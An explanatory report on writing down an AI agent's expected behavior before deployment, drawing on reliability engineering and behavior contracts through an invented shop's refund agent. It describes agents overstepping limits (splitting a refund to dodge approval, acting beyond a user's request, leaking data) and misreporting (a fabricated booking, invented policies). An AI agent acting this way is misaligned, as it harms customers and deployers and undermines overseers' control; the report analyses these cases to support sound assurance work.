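# Specifying an AI Agent's Expected Behavior Before Deployment

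## What a behavioral envelope is

A behavioral envelope is the range of demands, actions, sequences and quantities that a deployer states in advance as expected of an AI agent. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service. The deployer is the organization that puts the agent into use and is responsible for that use, whether or not it built the underlying model.

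Ordinary business software has less need for such a statement, or none, because programmers wrote out the paths it can take. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, point out that an agent built on a large language model picks its steps while it runs, so the same reasoning process can produce useful, unsafe and off-purpose courses of action. Nobody can list what the agent will do by reading its program, so a deployer who wants to know whether it is behaving as intended has to write down the intended behavior separately.

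An invented online shop has a customer-service agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day. About 6,000 are questions about order status, 2,500 concern returns, 1,200 refunds and 300 account changes. The agent has three tools, which let it look up an order, issue a refund and send an email. For an account change, it emails the details to the staff. It may pay refunds of up to 100 euros each on its own, but a member of staff must approve larger ones.

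An agent's trajectory, also called a trace or transcript, is the full record of a task from request to final answer. Suppose a customer writes that a blender arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, finds a price of 64 euros, issues the refund, gets a confirmation from the payment service, emails the customer and replies briefly in the chat. The trajectory includes the customer's request and all of these steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of things when the task ends. For example, a flight-booking agent can report a booking when the database holds no reservation. In the blender case, the email promising 64 euros is part of the trajectory, while the outcome is whether the shop sent the money.

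Misaligned behavior is conduct that goes against what the deployer or the user wants for reasons other than a lack of skill. An agent that misreads an order number and refunds the wrong item has made a mistake. If a 180-euro refund needs approval and the agent issues two 90-euro refunds instead, it has bypassed a rule it could have followed. Real cases are often less clear, because a log of tool calls shows what an agent did but gives limited evidence of why.

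### Demand, forecast and permission

People who describe an agent's expected behavior easily confuse three kinds of statement. A profile of demands describes what customers will ask for, such as 12% of tasks being refunds. Reliability engineers, following John Musa, call a list of such demands with their probabilities an operational profile. A forecast describes what the agent will probably do, for example that it will pay more than 100 euros without asking in one refund task out of 200. A permission describes what the agent may do, for example that it must never pay more than 100 euros without asking.

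In *The meaning of requirements*, the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) borrows two terms from grammar that distinguish these. An indicative statement claims that something is true, and an optative statement expresses a wish. The profile and the forecast are indicative, so events can prove them wrong. The permission is optative, so an agent can break it, but no observation can make it false. Jackson noted that a program may have both given and desired properties, and that engineers need to keep them apart. For example, the shop's agent tends to overpay, which is a given property, and is required not to, which is a desired one.

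Each statement can hold while another fails. If the profile and the forecast are both right, the agent handles 1,200 refund tasks a day and makes an unapproved overpayment in one out of 200, so it breaks the permission six times a day. If a batch of faulty kettles raises refunds from 12% of tasks to 30%, the profile is wrong but the forecast still holds, because the agent still overpays in one refund task out of 200. That now means fifteen overpayments a day. If a model update makes the agent so cautious that it passes every refund to the staff, it never breaks the permission, but the forecast is wrong and 1,200 customers a day are waiting for a human.

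An agent can also follow every rule and still not produce the result the deployer wanted. Jackson explained why using three terms. The requirement (R) is a condition that someone wants to hold in the world. The environment assertion (E) describes what holds in the environment whatever the machine does. The specification (S) is a rule for the machine that mentions only events and states at its interface with the world. The design works if R follows from E and S together. Suppose the shop wants to pay only for goods that have come back (R). It allows a refund only when the warehouse record shows the parcel as received (S), and it relies on that record being true (E). If a courier starts marking parcels as received at pick-up, E fails. The agent can then follow S in all 1,200 refund tasks, and the shop will still pay for goods that never arrive.

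What an agent is authorized to do also differs from what it can do. The payment service's settings might let the agent's account issue a refund of 5,000 euros, but that does not authorize the agent to issue one. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for planning agent deployments, bases its scale of authorized independence on this distinction.

### Competing uses of the word

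Authors do not agree on which of these statements an "envelope" contains.

Several research papers use "behavioral envelope" or a similar term for limits declared in advance. Luo and Leon-Garcia define the behavioral envelope as the set of permitted traces. It fixes, among other things, which tools and data each agent may access, how much discretion it has, where a human must review, whether it may start other agents and how much it may spend. They add that a trace can stay inside the envelope and still fail to do the job well, which they leave to other tests. Cuneo and colleagues describe an "Agent Operating Envelope" of permitted actions and escalation conditions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an "operational envelope" as the formally specified space within which an agent is certified to operate.

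*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a "delegation envelope" that also has a border zone. The agent acts on its own inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. The shop's refund rule works roughly this way. The agent issues an 80-euro refund, must ask the staff about a 140-euro refund, and should take no action on a request to change a stranger's account. Because software often has to infer whether an action is in bounds, the paper also gives a probabilistic version, in which the confidence needed to act stays the same or rises as the action becomes more serious.

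Security vendors and their advisers often use the term for a range of behavior learned through observation. NHI Management Group, which publishes guidance on the identities of software services and agents, defines the behavioral envelope as the observed range of normal activity and acknowledges that definitions vary across vendors. Its own usage also varies, since its *Agent Behavioural Boundary* uses "policy envelope" for what an agent may do. Hirschberg (2026), in *Runtime-Derived Least Privilege for AI Agents*, describes a commercial product whose envelope takes two to four weeks of observation to settle. "Envelope" can also have a narrower meaning, close to a budget. The "operating envelope" of Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, consists of caps on delay, text processed, tool calls and cost, plus a few absolute security prohibitions. A separate document covers the rest of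 the expected behavior.

The distinction between declaring and observing is older than AI agents. COAST's *Intrusion Classification*, a 1999 page from a Purdue University security group, starts from the principle that an intrusion exists only relative to a policy on what a system allows. It then presents Dorothy Denning's 1987 model, which assumes that break-ins involve abnormal use, so a profile of normal use can expose them. With this approach, nobody has to write the policy out in full. But a learned profile includes whatever happened during the learning period. If the shop's agent has split large refunds since its first morning, splitting them counts as normal. Learning an envelope also requires an agent already at work, or at least a rehearsal, so a deployer cannot use this method alone to know what to expect on the first day.

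This report uses the term in the declared sense, but the envelope covers more than permissions. The shop's envelope includes the 100-euro rule and a rule that emails go only to the customer concerned or to staff. It also includes the 60/25/12/3 mix, the usual order of steps (look up the order, then refund) and ordinary quantities, say at most five look-ups per task. The closest of the uses above is in *The Missing Layer in Agent Security*, a personal post by Phatak, a product manager, where a support agent's envelope lists its expected workflows alongside budgets such as 50 actions per session. A deviation is an action or pattern that falls outside the envelope. It may break a rule or just be unexpected. A behavior contract is an envelope written so that a program or a grader can check a trajectory against it.

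### Inside or outside, acceptable or harmful

A check against the envelope classifies a trajectory as inside or outside it. A person who reads the trajectory afterwards may judge it acceptable or harmful, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Acceptable | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the envelope** | The agent looks up an order and refunds 40 euros for a shirt that is back in the warehouse. | The agent splits a 180-euro refund into two of 90 euros, and nobody approves either. |
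| **Outside the envelope** | A customer asks about eleven parcels, and the agent makes eleven look-ups where the shop expected five at most. | The agent emails one customer's order history to a stranger. |

The check and the reader agree about the shirt and the leaked order history, so those cases cause no trouble for the method. The other two cells, where they disagree, are an old problem in computer security. In *An Introduction to Intrusion Detection*, Sundaram observed that intrusive and anomalous activity overlap only partly, so looking for anomalies produces false alarms and also misses intrusions that are not anomalous. Sundaram considered the missed intrusions far more serious.

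An agent can do plenty of harm while staying within its limits. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, use a case much like the shop's, in which an agent has valid authority to issue refunds up to a threshold and a refund below it passes the access check. The check does not test whether that refund needed a manager or the customer's consent, or fell in a period when the company had suspended refunds. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a recipe assistant that may query a database and uses that permission to read medical records, although it does not need them to suggest dinner.

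Phatak describes a support agent that reads a customer's account, formats the data as a spreadsheet file and emails it to an outside address. A policy that checks each call separately allows all three steps, even though together they are a data breach. The shop's envelope would catch this because it limits where emails go. It would not catch a chatbot that makes up a returns policy. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), chatbots sometimes fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy, and courts, regulators and insurers are leaving businesses to bear the cost. Such a conversation can consist of one look-up and one polite reply, so someone has to compare the reply with the real policy to find the fault.

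Behavior inside the envelope can cause harm without being misaligned. When the courier's false records lead the agent to refund goods that never come back, the shop loses money even though the agent behaved as it should.

Anthropic gives an example of the opposite cell from a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight. The model found a loophole in the written policy, which gave the user a better solution but failed the test as written. Whether that is acceptable depends on who is judging. The passenger would be pleased, but an airline that had deployed the agent might want the loophole closed and the booking reversed.

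A harmless action can also be unacceptable. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent archives several threads and deletes a few promotional messages. Emily loses nothing of value, but she had asked only for suggestions. The researchers tested four models in various configurations on 286 tasks built around such oversteps, producing 6,864 trajectories. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of them. On matched tasks, the rate was 17.9% where the overstep would cause direct harm and 20.8% where it would not. Each task puts some pressure on the agent toward a known overstep, so these figures don't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. They do suggest that checking only for damage would miss much of what agents do without authorization.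 In the shop, then, a harmless deviation is a false alarm only if the reviewer would accept the agent doing it again.

An envelope's value depends largely on these two cells. The staff will read mainly the trajectories that fall outside the envelope, so harmful ones inside it go unreviewed, and people may trust them more than if there had been no check. Acceptable deviations take up the staff's time. If 1% of the shop's tasks fall outside for innocent reasons, that adds 100 trajectories to review every day, and people who find nothing wrong in the first few hundred are likely to skim the rest.

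Tightening a limit catches more bad behavior but also flags more acceptable behavior, and loosening it does the reverse. If the shop lowers its ceiling from five look-ups to two, it will flag more odd searches, but also every customer who has three parcels on the way. Choosing better things to measure can help more. Adding a limit on the total refunded per order to the limit per refund puts the two 90-euro payments outside the envelope without affecting the 40-euro shirt. However, the shop has to think of that limit before the agent goes live, and the limit still wouldn't catch the invented returns policy.

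## How reliability engineers build an operational profile

The shop's 60/25/12/3 mix is an operational profile. Engineers wrote such profiles for telephone systems decades before anyone deployed an AI agent. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories developed the idea with two co-authors in a 1987 book. According to *The Operational Profile* (Musa, 1996), the original purpose was to make tests as realistic as possible, so that reliability measured in testing would reflect real use.

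Reliability here means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time or number of demands, under stated conditions. A failure occurs when the system does not do what its users need, and a fault is the defect in the program that causes the failure. A fault may cause no failures for years if nobody makes the request that triggers it, so the same program can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another.

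### From customers to probabilities

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, builds the profile in five steps, each dividing the product's use more finely. The customer profile lists the kinds of organization that buy the product, with the share of each. The user profile lists the kinds of people who work with it, since clerks and system administrators do different things. The system-mode profile separates conditions such as normal traffic, overload and maintenance. The functional profile lists the tasks users want done. Finally, the operational profile lists the operations a tester can run, which are those the finished program carries out to do these tasks.

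Engineers multiply the shares from successive steps. Suppose private customers send 90% of the shop's tasks and business customers 10%, and refunds make up 10% of the private tasks and 30% of the business ones. Refunds are then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12% of all tasks. Keeping the two groups separate lets the shop recalculate that figure if it wins more business customers.

A later tutorial, *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014), uses a more direct procedure, also with five steps. The engineer identifies who or what can start an operation, lists the operations, reviews the list with experts, finds out how often each operation occurs, and turns those rates into probabilities.

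Musa's standard example is Fone Follower, a disguised version of a real AT&T project. Subscribers phone the service and enter the numbers where they expect to be at different times, and it forwards their calls and faxes. If nobody answers a voice call, the service tries the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then voice mail. Briand (2010), in *Introduction to Software Reliability Estimation*, lists four initiators that together start eleven operations: subscribers, system administrators, the telephone network and Fone Follower itself, which runs its own maintenance.

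| Operation | Started by | Times per hour | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | Network | 18,000 | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | Network | 17,000 | 0.17 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | Network | 17,000 | 0.17 |
| Fax call | Network | 15,000 | 0.15 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after paging | Network | 12,000 | 0.12 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after paging | Network | 10,000 | 0.10 |
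| Enter phone numbers | Subscriber | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| Audit part of the number database | Fone Follower | 900 | 0.009 |
| Add a subscriber | Administrator | 50 | 0.0005 |
| Delete a subscriber | Administrator | 50 | 0.0005 |
| Recover from hardware failure | Fone Follower | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

The rates add up to about 100,000 operations an hour, and dividing each operation's rate by that total gives that operation's probability. Recovery from a hardware failure happens about once every ten hours, or once in a million operations.

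Voice calls take up five rows because the program has to do something different for each, even though every caller wants to reach the subscriber. Musa and Williams advise that each operation should involve substantially different processing from the others, with a rough guideline of more than 100 lines of code, because different code is likely to contain different faults. They say a list usually has 20 to several hundred operations and takes about half a staff hour per operation.

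The rates can come from an earlier release, system logs or business records. Musa writes in the StickyMinds article *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* that even a new product usually has some figures, because a company wants a business case before it approves development, and the business case has to estimate how much customers will use each function. When no figures are available, people estimate the rates. Musa considered a profile with errors far better than none.

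### Choosing tests and deciding when to release

In *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model*, Musa (1999) assigned 15% of Fone Follower's test cases to fax calls because they make up 15% of its operations. If a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used operations will still have been tested the most.

Musa and Williams use a small calculation to show the benefit of dividing time in proportion to use. A system has two operations, A with 90% of the use and B with 10%. Each contains ten faults, and the team has ten hours and can find and fix one fault an hour. If it spends five hours on each operation, five faults remain in each, and the average number of remaining faults, weighted by use, is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If it spends nine hours on A and one on B, one fault remains in A and nine in B, and the average falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

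The same arithmetic, however, implies that the team should spend all ten hours on A, leaving no faults in A and ten in B, for a score of 1.0. A measure based only on frequency encourages teams to neglect rare operations, even when they are important. A strictly proportional set of 1,000 test cases would include none for recovery from hardware failure. Musa therefore used the profile together with information about how critical each operation is, and the tutorial advises running every operation at least once unless it is both very rare and non-critical.

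Testing in proportion to use also produces a failure rate that applies outside the laboratory. Musa tracked the ratio of the measured failure rate to the target rate. For Fone Follower, this ratio started near 16. In theory a product is ready for release when the ratio falls to 1, but Musa waited for 0.5 to allow for statistical error. He also wanted the faults behind any outstanding severe failures fixed first.

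The target for the whole Fone Follower service was 200 failures per million calls. Subtracting 95 for the telephone network, 1 for the hardware and 4 for an outside vendor's operating system leaves 100 for the service's own software. To decide whether to accept a purchased component, a tester runs demands from the profile and records when failures occur, without repairing anything. In Musa's example, the target is 4 failures per million calls. The third failure comes after 1.25 million calls, when the target would have allowed five, so the tester accepts the component. At the settings Briand recommends, such a test has a 10% risk of accepting a component that fails twice as often as the target. Like Musa's tester, a deployer that rents a model from an AI company cannot repair it but can test it on its own mix of tasks.

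### Calculating the failure rate in use

The profile turns separate test results into one figure for use as a whole. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the standard formula for the probability of failure on demand:

P(failure) = Σ p(x) · f(x)

The sum runs over every possible demand x. The profile supplies p(x), the probability that the next demand is x. For an ordinary program, f(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise. Nobody can test every demand separately, so engineers group similar ones and let f be the failure rate within each group. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) does this for image classifiers. It divides the possible inputs into small cells and weights the error rate in each cell by the probability that an input falls there.

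Suppose the shop has measured how often its agent fails at each type of task.

| Task type | Share of tasks | Failure rate | Share × rate | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 6 |
| Returns | 25% | 0.4% | 0.10% | 10 |
| Refunds | 12% | 1% | 0.12% | 12 |
| Account changes | 3% | 5% | 0.15% | 15 |
| All tasks | 100% | | 0.43% | 43 |

Account changes make up 3% of the work but more than a third of the failures. If the shop had tested equal numbers of each type and taken the plain average, it would have estimated a failure rate of 1.6%, nearly four times the true figure. This mistake is easy to make because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, people who assemble data for AI systems often balance the categories on purpose. Testing equal numbers works well if the shop then weights each type's result by its share of real use. It also gives a more precise rate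 for account changes, because a proportional sample would contain few of them.

At a failure rate of 0.43%, the chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure is 0.9957 to the power of 100, or about 65%. For 1,000 tasks, it is about 1%. The overall rate also doesn't show differences between customers. Someone who only asks where parcels are sees one failure in 1,000 requests, while someone who keeps changing delivery addresses sees one in 20.

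The total also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Six of the twelve daily refund failures could be the unapproved overpayments forecast earlier, and the other six emails with the wrong order number. The shop should probably run the same calculation for overpayments alone.

### What a run of clean tests supports

An agent that passes every test may still fail on demands the tests missed. The number of tests limits how high its failure rate can plausibly be.

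If an agent fails each test independently with probability p, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 tests without a failure support an upper limit of 1% on the failure probability, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such tests. The confidence level is 95%, meaning that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

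With a failure rate of 0.43%, the shop's agent would pass 300 tests in a row about 27% of the time. A clean run would not be unusual enough to investigate, and the failure rate is below the 1% limit. But a shop that took the clean run to mean the agent was nearly perfect would be surprised by 43 failures on the first day.

The limit applies to the mix as a whole and is much weaker for rare tasks. A sample of 30,000 tasks from the shop's profile contains about 900 account changes. If all of them succeed, the limit for account changes is 3/900, or one in 300, which would still allow one failed account change a day. Very strict targets would take too long to test. Briand cites a typical requirement for critical flight systems of one failure in a billion flying hours and notes that testing cannot demonstrate it. Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating it would take three billion failure-free hours,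 or about 340,000 years.

Zhao sets out several assumptions behind these calculations, including that the tests come from the same profile as real use. Bell Labs engineers measured a different reliability in a beta test than they had expected. A 1990 Bell Labs paper, *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process*, attributed the gap to differences in the profile.

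The tests also have to be independent. If the shop takes 300 requests and has a program reword each one 100 times, it has 30,000 tests. But if the agent's success depends mainly on the underlying request, the evidence is closer to that from 300 tests, and the limit goes back to 1%. The grader has to be accurate too, because one that misses half of all failures doubles the limit to 6/n.

Finally, the system has to stay the same and start each test from the same state. If the agent or the mix of tasks changes, the old result may no longer apply. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) shows how to adjust a worst-case reliability bound to a new profile, using the change in how often each segment of the program's code runs. This method is little help with a language model, which runs much the same code whatever the request.

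### Why a count of faults is not a measure of reliability

In 1984 Edward Adams published a study of faults in nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Engineers could observe such rare faults because many customers ran the same products. With 5,000 installations, a 5,000-year fault causes a failure about once a year.

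Zhao uses the study to show that removing 100 of these faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A program with hundreds of known faults can therefore be more reliable than a program with three. Adams found that most of the benefit from preventive repairs came from a small number of high-rate faults, and repairs can introduce new faults.

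A similar problem arises when a shop asks specialists to attack its agent before launch and they find 40 ways to make it misbehave. The shop should want to know about all of them, but the count doesn't show how often customers will trigger any of them. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that engineers can fix their causes, from acceptance testing, which treats the system as if it were already in use to determine whether its failure rate is low enough. Testing from a profile is well suited to acceptance testing, but Briand considers it not very effective for finding defects, since most of the tests cover common requests that probably work.

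A tester can sometimes do both jobs with one set of tests by running suspicious cases more often than they occur in use, then weighting the results by how often those cases actually occur. This works only for cases in the test set, so if nobody tested refunds to expired cards, weighting can't produce a failure rate for them.

Rarity also protects a deployer less when the agent handles many tasks. The shop's agent handles 3.65 million a year, so a failure that occurs once in a million tasks will happen three or four times a year. An attacker who discovers the wording that triggers the failure can send it all day. The profile's failure rate is an average over ordinary customers, so it gives no assurance against someone who picks requests to make the agent fail.

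### What carries over to language models

Most published results for language models are scores on fixed test sets, called benchmarks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method for turning such scores into estimates of reliability. The paper defines reliability much as Musa would have, as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile.

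The method arranges tasks in a hierarchy. Coding and law might be separate domains, with Python and C++ as subdomains of coding. The method treats results in Python as some evidence about C++, but it doesn't treat results in coding as evidence about law. The profile sets the weights at each level, so a Python programmer, a software company and the model's vendor can each get a figure for their own use.

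The "imprecise probability" in the title refers to what the assessor believes before testing. Bayesian statistics combines this prior belief with the data, but people often disagree about the prior, so HIP-LLM uses a set of priors and reports the range of resulting estimates. Suppose a coin gives 3 heads in 10 tosses, and the assessor's prior belief carries the weight of two extra tosses, with a share of heads anywhere from 20% to 80%. The estimated probability of heads then ranges from 28% to 38%. With 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the same priors give a range of 30.0% to 30.1%, so the disagreement hardly matters. This range is called a posterior envelope, which is unrelated to a behavioral envelope.

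GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Zhao reports that changing only the operational profile, here the assumed mix of the two tasks, substantially changed the model's estimated reliability. Using a simple weighted average as a rough guide, a user whose work is 80% the first task and 20% the second would see about 84% success, and a user with the opposite mix about 62%. Both these mixes and Zhao's are illustrations rather than measurements of real use. GPT-4o is also long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose success rate varies between tasks.

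HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents violate this assumption because memory and tool use make one result depend on another, so agents would need a fundamentally different model.

Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, published a broader list in November 2026 of ten things an assessor has to settle before making a reliability claim. Here is how they apply to the shop.

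| Consideration | What the shop has to decide |
|---|---|
| Claim | What it wants to show, say that fewer than 1% of refund tasks fail seriously |
| Unit | Whether one task is a single message or the whole exchange with a customer |
| Failure and severity | How much worse a refund to the wrong person is than an awkward email |
| Judging procedure | Who or what decides that a task failed, and how often that judge is wrong |
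| Failure process | Whether tasks simply pass or fail, or fail by degrees |
| Dependence | Which tasks are likely to fail together, for example during a warehouse outage |
| Operational profile | How finely to divide the 60/25/12/3 mix |
| Local robustness | How much success varies with the wording of the same request |
| Uncertainty | What upper limit the evidence supports, and at what confidence |
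| Lifetime of the claim | Which changes to the model, instructions or customers call for new tests |

Several of these would have been familiar to Musa. Local robustness is a larger problem for language models than for ordinary software. Programmers can make a calculator ignore spaces, so that "17+25" and "17 + 25" always give the same answer, but a language model has no such guarantee. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. "Refund request" may be one line in the shop's profile, but customers will phrase it in thousands of ways, and the agent could succeed with some and fail with others. Testing one standard wording 1,000 times would not show how the agent handles the rest.

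The definition of failure can change the result just as much. If handing a task to the staff always counts as a success, an agent that hands over everything has a failure rate of zero. Before looking at the results, the shop has to decide which handovers are acceptable.

Zhao illustrates the decision with an imaginary company's support assistant for billing disputes. The company will accept the assistant only if the 95% upper limit on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. Its tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper limit of 2.9%, so the company does not accept the assistant. The true rate may well be below 2.5%, and more tests might show that. Zhao presents the ten considerations as a research agenda and has not validated them together as a method.

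### Demands do not determine actions

The billing assistant in Zhao's example can read accounts and recommend steps but cannot change anything. Zhao leaves full agents to later research. Assessing them would require examining the whole trajectory, including harmful side effects on the way to a correct answer, along with permissions, available tools and human intervention. An agent's early actions can also change the conditions it faces later.

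For Fone Follower, a row such as "fax call" describes both a demand and what the program does about it, so a list of its eleven operations covers nearly everything the program does. The shop's four task types cover only what customers ask for. In response to a single refund request, the agent could pay once, pay twice, ask the staff or email the order history to the wrong address.

The formula for failure shows what is missing. For an agent it needs another term:

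P(failure) = Σ p(x) Σ q(t | x) · F(x, t)

Here q(t | x) is the probability that the agent responds to demand x with trajectory t, and F(x, t) is 1 if that trajectory is unacceptable and 0 otherwise. The profile supplies only p. Tests can estimate how often the agent fails if it behaves in tests as it does in use, but someone must first define F by deciding which trajectories are unacceptable.

Suppose the shop tests two agents on the same 10,000 tasks, so the profile is the same for both. One agent splits large refunds and the other asks for approval. If the grader only checks that customers received the right amount, the agents could have the same failure rate, and the one that splits refunds might look better because its customers wait less.

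## What an envelope contains and how it is made checkable

To distinguish the agent that splits refunds from the one that asks for approval, the shop has to write rules for which trajectories are acceptable. A program can check some of these rules, for example by comparing a tool's name with a list, but deciding whether a reply answered the customer's question takes judgment. The table divides an envelope into five layers, starting with the easiest to check.

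| Layer | A rule for the shop's agent | How to check it | Likely author and document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and data | Use only the look-up, refund and email tools | Compare each call with a list | Engineers, in the access settings |
| Order of actions | Get approval before refunding more than 100 euros | Compare each call with earlier ones | Refunds manager, in the refund procedure |
| Quantities | Make at most five look-ups per task | Keep a running count | Engineers and finance staff, in a list of limits |
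| Acceptable outcomes | The customer gets the refund due, or a member of staff takes over | Inspect the payment and order records, and grade the reply | Customer-service manager, in the success criteria |
| Purpose | Help customers with their own orders from this shop | Read the exchange and judge it | Business owner, in the agent's job description |

Checking each layer generally takes more information than checking the one above it. A rule about tools can be checked from the call the agent is about to make, while a rule about order also requires the earlier calls. Checking an outcome requires looking beyond the trajectory at what happened to the money and the parcel. Purpose depends on what the customer meant and what the shop wanted, which may not be in the log. There are exceptions. For example, a program can easily confirm one outcome, that the payment service sent 64 euros.

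### Who writes the rules

Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services, recommends in *AGENTOPS01-BP01 Establish well-defined agent roles, responsibilities, and success criteria* that every agent have a written job description. The description should state the agent's purpose, who depends on it, how independently it works, how to measure its success, which topics are out of scope and when the agent must escalate. Business and technical staff should both sign the description, and a named person should keep it current.

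The job description for the shop's agent might say that its purpose is to settle questions about orders, returns, refunds and account changes. It would put other customers' orders off limits and require the agent to pass refund requests above 100 euros to staff. AWS warns against choosing measures because they are easy to collect, such as tracking a support agent's response time but not the share of problems it resolves. It also recommends building the limits into software, for example with a filter that blocks excluded topics. The guidance includes no measurements of whether agents with job descriptions behave better.

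The European Union's AI Act assigns the statement of purpose to the provider, roughly the company that supplies the system. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials. A provider's sales brochure can therefore widen the intended purpose. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft Commission guidance, advises providers not to promote high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk system.

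The Act's *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior. For example, a customer might ask the shop's agent for an ex-partner's delivery address. Under the draft guidance, such misuse does not in itself become part of the intended purpose, but the shop's envelope should still include it as a request the agent should expect and refuse.

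A shop that buys its agent therefore has two statements of purpose to compare, the vendor's and its own. If the vendor intended the agent only to answer questions, a job description that lets it pay refunds goes beyond that purpose.

### Grading a whole task

A job description is too loose for a program to check. Design by Contract, a method Bertrand Meyer developed for ordinary software, is one way to make it more precise. For each part of a program, the programmer states what must be true before it runs (preconditions), what must be true afterwards (postconditions), and what must stay true throughout (invariants).

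Song adapts the method to agents under the name Agentic Behavior Engineering. The contract has five parts, written b = (C, I, A, V, G). For a 140-euro refund at the shop, they could be:

- **C, context and preconditions:** the customer has logged in, and the agent can reach the order and warehouse records.
- **I, input domain:** a request for a refund on one order.
- **A, acceptable outcomes:** an approved refund, a refusal that gives the correct reason, or a handover to the staff.
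- **V, verdict:** a procedure that grades the trajectory as Pass, Fail or Indeterminate.
- **G, operating envelope:** the caps on time, cost and tool calls, and the absolute prohibitions.

The acceptable outcomes form a set because several trajectories can be equally good. For example, the agent may read the warehouse record before or after the order record, and a test that allowed only one sequence would wrongly fail some acceptable runs.

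Code checks facts such as the amount and the agent's permissions, while a language model grades qualities such as whether the explanation is faithful to the policy. A trajectory must pass both kinds of check. If a grader cannot reach a conclusion, the result is Indeterminate. Song counts an Indeterminate result as a failure for rules on safety and on when to abstain, but for rules on quality, Song leaves it out of the pass rate and reports it separately.

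The contract also has to distinguish missing evidence from evidence that something did not happen. If the warehouse system times out, the agent doesn't know whether the parcel arrived, so it should not tell the customer that it didn't arrive. Song labels each required item as resolved, empty, failed or out of date. If any item is not resolved, the agent may only withhold a decision or pass the case to a person, and it must name the missing item.

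Song sorts results into five classes: prohibited actions, incorrect conclusions, avoidable abstentions, appropriate abstentions and correct resolutions. The shop could require zero prohibited actions and limit avoidable abstentions, so an agent that handed every task to the staff would fail.

In Song's method, the business owner approves the intended behavior and an engineering lead helps write the evidence requirements. Each rule in the contract has a permanent number. Tests and monitoring software refer to the rules by number, and the contract never mentions those tools, so engineers can rename one without asking the business owner to approve a new contract. The team then writes scenarios for normal requests, borderline cases, technical failures and attacks. Song suggests starting with one important decision and about 8 to 20 scenarios.

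Because an agent may succeed once and fail on the next attempt, Song runs each test case k times, usually three to five, and counts it as passed only if every run passes. This measure is called pass^k. An agent with a 98% chance of success on a case would pass five runs in a row about 90% of the time.

Song requires a score of 100% on safety rules, but a perfect score doesn't rule out failures in deployment. By the 3/n rule, even 100 independent runs without a failure would only support an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, or 36 bad refund tasks a day at the shop. Twenty cases run five times each provide weaker evidence, because repeated runs of the same case aren't independent.

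Song's first example is a small program, with no language model, that allocates electricity demand between two data centers. When the record for one center is missing, an ordinary version treats its capacity as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version written to the contract reports insufficient evidence. Song wrote both versions and the three test scenarios, which ran in under 0.05 seconds. The second example, which uses invented numbers, is an agent that approves product reviews. An edit to its instructions raises the overall score but also makes it publish three reviews containing personal data. The examples make the method clear but do not show how many violations it would find in a working agent.

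### Allowing for recovery

The contract in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes violations that matter every time from those that matter only if the agent keeps repeating them. A refund to a stranger is a serious failure, but a curt sentence followed by a polite one may not be.

The contract lists preconditions, invariants, governance rules and recovery steps. Invariants, such as "no personal data in the reply", apply to the state of the task, and governance rules, such as a spending limit, apply to actions. Both can be hard or soft. An agent breaches the contract if it breaks a hard one even once, but it may break a soft one if it recovers soon enough. Recovery usually means prompting the model again with a correction, and can go as far as calling a human or ending the session.

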